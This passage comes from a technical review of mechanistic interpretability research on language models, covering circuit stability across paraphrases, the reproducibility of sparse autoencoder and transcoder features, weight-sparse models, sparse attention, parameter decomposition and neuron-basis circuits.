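Here $L$ is the lead of the correct answer over the alternatives, in logits, and $q'$ is a corrupted version of the query. If the model's lead is 3 on the query and 1 on the corrupted version, a circuit with a lead of 2.5 scores 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A lead of 3.5 would also score 0.75, because overshooting lowers the score as much as falling short by the same amount.

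In one indirect-object example, the circuit found from a query failed to reproduce the model's answer to that query, but circuits found from its "paraphrases" succeeded. For this task, the paraphrases were other prompts from the dataset, with some of the words changed. The researchers compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one found by averaging over 1,000 prompts, one from the original query, and one from each of five paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges, and another 23 were in every circuit except the one from the original query.

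Circuits found for different wordings of a prompt had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.3. Rewording a prompt therefore changes more than half of the circuit, but the overlap is still far greater than chance. At that similarity, two circuits of 500 edges each would share about 230 edges, compared with about 8 if the edges were selected at random.

Wu and Barez use this variation to find better circuits. They build one circuit from the query and one from each of nine paraphrases, then keep the one that scores highest on the original query. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model's total) reached an average score of 0.6 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Circuits built from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to match that. Choosing the best of ten circuits will raise the score somewhat by luck, but on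 astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had over 50,000 edges.

These results suggest that much of the difference between paraphrases' circuits comes from errors in scoring the edges. If the circuits differed only because the model handled each wording differently, each query's own circuit should have matched it best.

Features in attribution graphs also recur across prompts, although the graphs are far from identical. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares graphs for five wordings of prompts with the same answer. The sets of features overlapped more than expected by chance, and individual features responded very similarly across wordings. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model comes to encode a concept such as toxicity, rather than how it chooses a word. Over 100 prompts, the graphs differed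 at the periphery of the mechanism, but the features that best predicted the concept's strength appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A random feature rarely appears in a graph, so even these features may be missing from many graphs.

### Do feature dictionaries agree?

A feature account also depends on method, because someone has to train the dictionary. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and a different seed can lead to different features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes how researchers compare two such dictionaries by pairing their features one to one so that the paired directions are as similar as possible. On a strict count, a feature is shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both cases.

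In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when trained from different random seeds. Sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active depended more on the seed than an older design that penalises total activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

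Larger dictionaries agree less. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches between seeds for three sizes of SAE, along with the share of features that persist, meaning that they also have a match in every larger dictionary tested:

| Features in the dictionary | Matched in another seed | Persist in larger dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 72.6% |
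| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 48.5% |

The percentage of features that matched fell as the dictionary grew, but the larger SAEs still found many more reproducible features.

The results are worse for transcoders, which matter more here because attribution graphs use them to define edges. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies the same kind of test to two transcoders that differ only in their seed, and finds just 22,000 stable features in a dictionary of a million. That is close to the MLP layer's own 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activity separately. Under most training settings, more than half of the stable features corresponded to single neurons, even though transcoders are supposed to find better units than neurons.

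A feature that fails to reappear may still describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each SAE feature was to recur in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But groups of unstable features often covered the same small region of activation space across SAEs, although each SAE divided that region differently.

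For example, suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region with features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another describes it with features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both cover the region completely, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one and a feature in the other is 2/3. With a threshold of 0.7, none of the features would count as shared.

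An edge can be no more reproducible than the two features it connects. If each feature had a 30% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, both ends of an edge would reappear only 9% of the time. The edges that matter most should reappear more often, since stable features carry most of the signal. If another dictionary only divides a region differently, the region's total influence on a later feature can stay the same even though the individual edges change.

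### Real redundancy, or mechanisms hidden by averaging?

Redundancy in the model would explain why different methods find different circuits that are equally faithful. Earlier evidence gives this explanation some support, such as Kamath and colleagues' finding that other heads compensated when part of the attention to "Sally" was suppressed. If several sets of edges are each sufficient for the behavior, that is a fact about the model, but an edge's membership in a particular circuit is not. Claims about single interventions also survive, because cutting a given edge on a given prompt has one definite effect however many alternative circuits there are.

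However, redundancy cannot explain why a query's own circuit fails where a paraphrase's circuit succeeds, or why gradient estimates vary more than the exact effects they approximate. Better scoring should remove that part of the variation. The most direct evidence of redundancy is the pair of circuits with only 96 edges in common, but the model failed without the first circuit, which weakens that evidence.

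The other reply is that averaging over prompts hides distinct mechanisms. For example, the three-edge chain seemed essential only while the researchers pooled the two name orders. Franco and colleagues' finding that head (9,9) receives different signals in the two orders also supports this reply. Averaging can also discard an edge that is crucial to one query. Wu and Barez use this to explain why averaging over paraphrases worked no better than using the query alone.

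Still, circuits for single prompts are noisy, so a difference between two of them is weak evidence of two mechanisms. A better test would measure exact edge effects separately for each name order. If the model uses a different mechanism for each order, the effects should vary much less within each order than across all the prompts. If they vary just as much, name order doesn't explain the variation.

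The evidence for a stable core is currently stronger for features than for edges. Gerasimov and colleagues tested many models, layers and types of SAE, and found that the features that recur also matter most. For edges, the comparable evidence comes from a single task. 11 edges in GPT-2 perform most of it, and 66 edges recur across seven circuits for it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of overlap counts every edge equally, so weighting edges by their effects might show a more stable core than their results suggest.

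## Can a model be built or decomposed so that its features and its edges are both simple?

Circuits would be easier to find if each feature depended on only a few others. Ordinary dictionary training limits how many features are active on any one token, but not how many connections each feature has. A feature can therefore depend slightly on thousands of earlier ones, and these weak connections can add up to a large effect.

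Researchers have tried to make both the features and the edges simple by changing the model, the dictionary or the unit of analysis. Others argue that the model's own neurons already give small circuits.

### Training a model with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

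The nodes in their circuits are the smallest parts of the model itself, such as a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a connection to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight, so finding the edges doesn't require training a dictionary or multiplying matrices.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at a fixed target. Removed nodes were held at their average values. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model with the same overall loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model in place severely damaged task performance.

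One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The sign of that signal determines which mark the model predicts.

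The main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found it without data from the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its 6 channels have 283 edges, and components they left out of their description add 1,217 more.

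Knowing the edges of the bracket circuit lets us predict a failure that the feature label gives no reason to expect. One channel represents how deeply the current list is nested, so "nesting depth" is a fair label for it. But an attention head computes the channel's value by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens. Suppose the signal is 1 on each open bracket and the model treats an average above 0.05 as a nested list. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

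The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers have also not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents this drawback as the trade-off for being sure that the model has no interference weights.

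To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark in a double-quoted string. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some concepts in corresponding ways, but they don't show that the models connect those concepts in the same way.

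### Small circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit is useful only if it shows what the full model does. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that such models have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. But he also found several signs that the pruning method can produce circuits the model does not use.

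The model normally completes a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she". Drori tested whether pruning could find a circuit that instead predicts "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. It found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

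Pruning also changed how the model did real tasks. In the full model, one head attended from the end of the prompt to the name. In the pruned version, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining channels carried almost nothing except names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one.

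Another test used sentences about two people, where the model should choose the pronoun that matches the first person. The two people always had opposite genders in the pruning prompts, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. A researcher relying on these circuits would have wrongly predicted how the model handles such prompts.

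Drori attributes the problem to the pruning rather than the sparse training. He set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would take about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. It is therefore unclear how badly the problem affects the original circuits. The successful prediction about long lists is good evidence that at least one of those circuits describes the full model.

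A commenter on Drori's post suggests that pruning a large network can go wrong because an optimiser can choose which nodes to remove so that their effects cancel to produce the right answer. They recommend removing random or deliberately harmful combinations of the supposedly irrelevant nodes instead of always removing them all. If the circuit is right, the answer should hardly change.

### Making attention sparse after training

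It is cheaper to simplify a model that already exists. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every attention connection between two tokens. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the same query and key vectors as the attention score, and a closed gate blocks the connection completely. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

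where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a limit close to the original model's loss.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a much larger open model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits that explained 90% of the preference for the correct answer needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges in these sparser models than in the originals.

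Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 and built attribution graphs. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the answer "small". Five heads carried 80% of this connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Having so few heads made it practical to investigate why they attended to "large". Features for "opposite" were part of the reason, which agrees with Kamath and colleagues' result for "petit" and "grand".

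The researchers argue that this gives a unified view of features and circuits. The two accounts do become easier to match, because a researcher can list the few heads behind each edge. But both are still needed, because the labels at the two ends of an edge do not show what else the connection depends on. The extra training may also have reorganised the new model's computation, so its circuits may differ from the original's.

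### Dictionaries with few connections

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train the dictionary to have simple connections. Gao and colleagues mention the *Jacobian sparse autoencoders* of Farnik and colleagues (2025) as one example. Their training penalises the derivatives of later features with respect to earlier ones:

$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial z_i^{\text{later}}}{\partial z_j^{\text{earlier}}}\right|$$

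If raising an earlier feature by 0.1 raises a later one by 0.05, the derivative is 0.5. The penalty pushes the dictionary towards features for which most of these derivatives are small. Small connections remain, so a researcher still has to decide which to draw. A derivative of zero does not rule out a connection, because a feature just below its threshold stays off after a small change in its input but may turn on after a large one.

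A *sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder* removes connections completely. It multiplies each virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a learned mask $M_{st}$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$z_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_s M_{st}\,V_{st}\,z_s\Big)$$

Training penalises the number of connections kept. A connection between two features that are never active together adds to this penalty and contributes nothing, so the penalty favours removing it. The same connections then apply to every text, which would give researchers a single map instead of a new graph for each prompt.

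The results so far are modest. In an early version for Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as the dictionary kept more connections. With about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked sensible, but it was doubtful that they gave more insight than an ordinary dictionary's largest virtual weights. Many features were never active, and the transcoder copied its attention patterns from the original model, so it could not explain them.

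This work also shows that the choice of features affects how simple the edges can be. If a dictionary has separate features for animals such as elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that responds to animals in general may need hundreds of connections, whereas it would need only one if the dictionary had a single "animal" feature. But the specific features may be better for another part of the model that treats elephants and cats differently. Which division is better depends on what later features use, so it can't be determined from the features' labels alone.

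### Dividing the weights instead of the activity

*Parameter decomposition* splits a model's weights into pieces that are each meant to do one job and that add up to the original model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, explain why the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was impractical. Each piece took as much memory as the whole model, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many pieces a typical input would use. The method also used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered, and these estimates are often poor.

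Their replacement splits each weight matrix into simpler matrices called *subcomponents*:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and writes a proportional amount of $u_c$ to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A small additional network estimates how important each subcomponent is on a given input, with a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and requires the model's output to stay the same:

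$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A penalty keeps the values of $g_c$ low. If $g_c$ is 0, the output should stay the same whether the subcomponent is removed completely, partly or not at all.

Testing many combinations of removals keeps cancellation from hiding important subcomponents, as it can in pruning. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the correct answer's logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all seemingly unimportant subcomponents together could miss that these two matter. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so a test of all combinations would identify both as important.

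The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides random combinations, they used an adversary that searches for the combination that damages the output most. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each token.

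When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with some importance, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the decomposition misses a good deal. It withstood a weak adversary with 20 steps of search fairly well, with the output diverging from the original by 0.83, but a stronger adversary with 160 steps raised the divergence to over 25. The researchers argue that a decomposition should not resist every possible adversary, but this is still a large gap.

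The decomposition did better in other comparisons. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders kept using more features as their dictionaries grew, mostly by splitting existing ones. When each method used its standard training, the decomposition also lost less performance than transcoders with the same number of active units. That advantage disappeared when they matched the training objectives, although the decomposition did better on tests that differed from its training.

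A subcomponent is hard to classify as either a node or an edge. It has a label and is important on some inputs, like a feature. But it also connects one direction to another, like an edge, and it is a part of the model's real weights. This might seem to merge the two levels, but the subcomponents still have to work together, as the attention layers show. Putting the decomposition into the formula for an attention score gives

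$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,c'} (x_q \cdot v_c)\,(u_c^{\top} R\,u_{c'})\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_k)$$

where $c$ runs over the subcomponents for queries, $c'$ runs over those for keys, and $R$ accounts for the distance between the two tokens. The middle factor shows how strongly two subcomponents interact at that distance.

In layer 1, for example, one query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent is active on "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Someone who read the two labels might guess this, but knowing that the subcomponents interact requires calculating the middle factor, which in effect means calculating an edge between them.

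The decomposition can also show that an edge between whole heads is too coarse. Several heads in layer 1 attend to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents that spans these heads, so a map of heads would have divided one mechanism among several nodes. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect.

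Some subcomponents may still combine two mechanisms. A few seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along $v_c$ or in the opposite direction. A single label for such a subcomponent would hide one of the two computations.

### Are neurons already good enough?

All of these methods assume that a model's neurons are poor units for circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They experimented on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kinds of subject–verb agreement as *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which had found that a circuit needed far fewer features than neurons.

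They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong values as neurons. An MLP layer computes each neuron's activation, then multiplies the activations by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier work had treated the coordinates of that output as neurons. Using the actual neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing the usual gradient method with *RelP*, which estimates a neuron's effect in a version of the model where the nonlinear steps are held fixed, closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which is comparable to the best circuits of SAE features.

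This result weakens the case for dictionaries, at least on this simple task. Neurons also have no reconstruction error and do not depend on a dictionary's random seed. But the title's claim applies much more clearly to nodes than to edges. When the researchers ranked the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read one by one. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, though by their own count of up to 500,000 candidates it would be at least 20%.

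Although the two tests may differ in other ways, their results also suggest that the ranking of edges is far from ideal. Only 19,900 pairs are possible among 200 neurons, so choosing good neurons and keeping all the connections between them should give a much smaller circuit than choosing edges did.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", much like the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found with a transcoder in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

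The similar explanations from two kinds of unit in different models are reassuring, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand based on their descriptions, which makes a match with the earlier groups more likely. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Using neurons removes the dictionary's errors from both accounts, but it doesn't make the edges easier to derive from the labels.

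### Separate spaces for identity and integration?

A different proposal, from *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), is that dictionaries capture only one kind of information, while a model's activity encodes two. These are *feature identity*, or which concepts are present, and *feature integration*, or how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy with "birthday" but anxiety with "diagnosis". On this view, a neuron that responds to several concepts may represent a relationship between them rather than store them together for lack of space.

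To test this, Claflin added two parts to an SAE for one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. One part is a further weighted sum of the features. The other depends on pairs of features:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i f_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} v_i v_j\,f_i f_j$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $v_i$ is its learned weight. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and 1, the pair contributes 3. If either feature is inactive, the pair contributes nothing.

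Compared with an ordinary SAE, training all the parts together reduced reconstruction error by 41.3% and lowered a measure of how much the reconstruction distorts the model's predictions by 51.9%. The weighted sum alone lowered that distortion measure by 50.9%, so adding the pairs contributed only one percentage point. An ordinary SAE's decoder also computes a weighted sum of features, so most of the improvement is not evidence of a separate integration space. Claflin accepts that a much larger SAE might learn some of these combinations.

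The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Claflin compares the joint model's error of 0.162 with an SAE's error of 0.275, but elsewhere reports an SAE with an error of 0.136, which would be better than the joint model. Claflin does not explain why the two SAE errors differ.

An intervention provides more direct evidence. Claflin trained a second SAE on the part of the system that handles pairs and found a feature that responded to the combination of formality and emotion. Changing this feature affected formal and casual words differently depending on how emotional they were (p = 0.027). The proposal predicts this, but the statistical result is weak, and Claflin had picked the feature from 7,500 candidates for its sensitivity to this combination. The texts that most activated such features also gave no clear idea of what the features mean.

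If the proposal were right, a catalogue of individual features would omit information about their combinations, and the two accounts would be complementary. Combinations plausibly matter, since the attention heads in the "opposite" example respond to pairs of features. But those experiments found the combination in the model's weights, whereas Claflin's pairs only help to reconstruct one layer's activity. Those pairs do not show that the model stores identity and integration in separate spaces, or that any later part of the model reads them separately.
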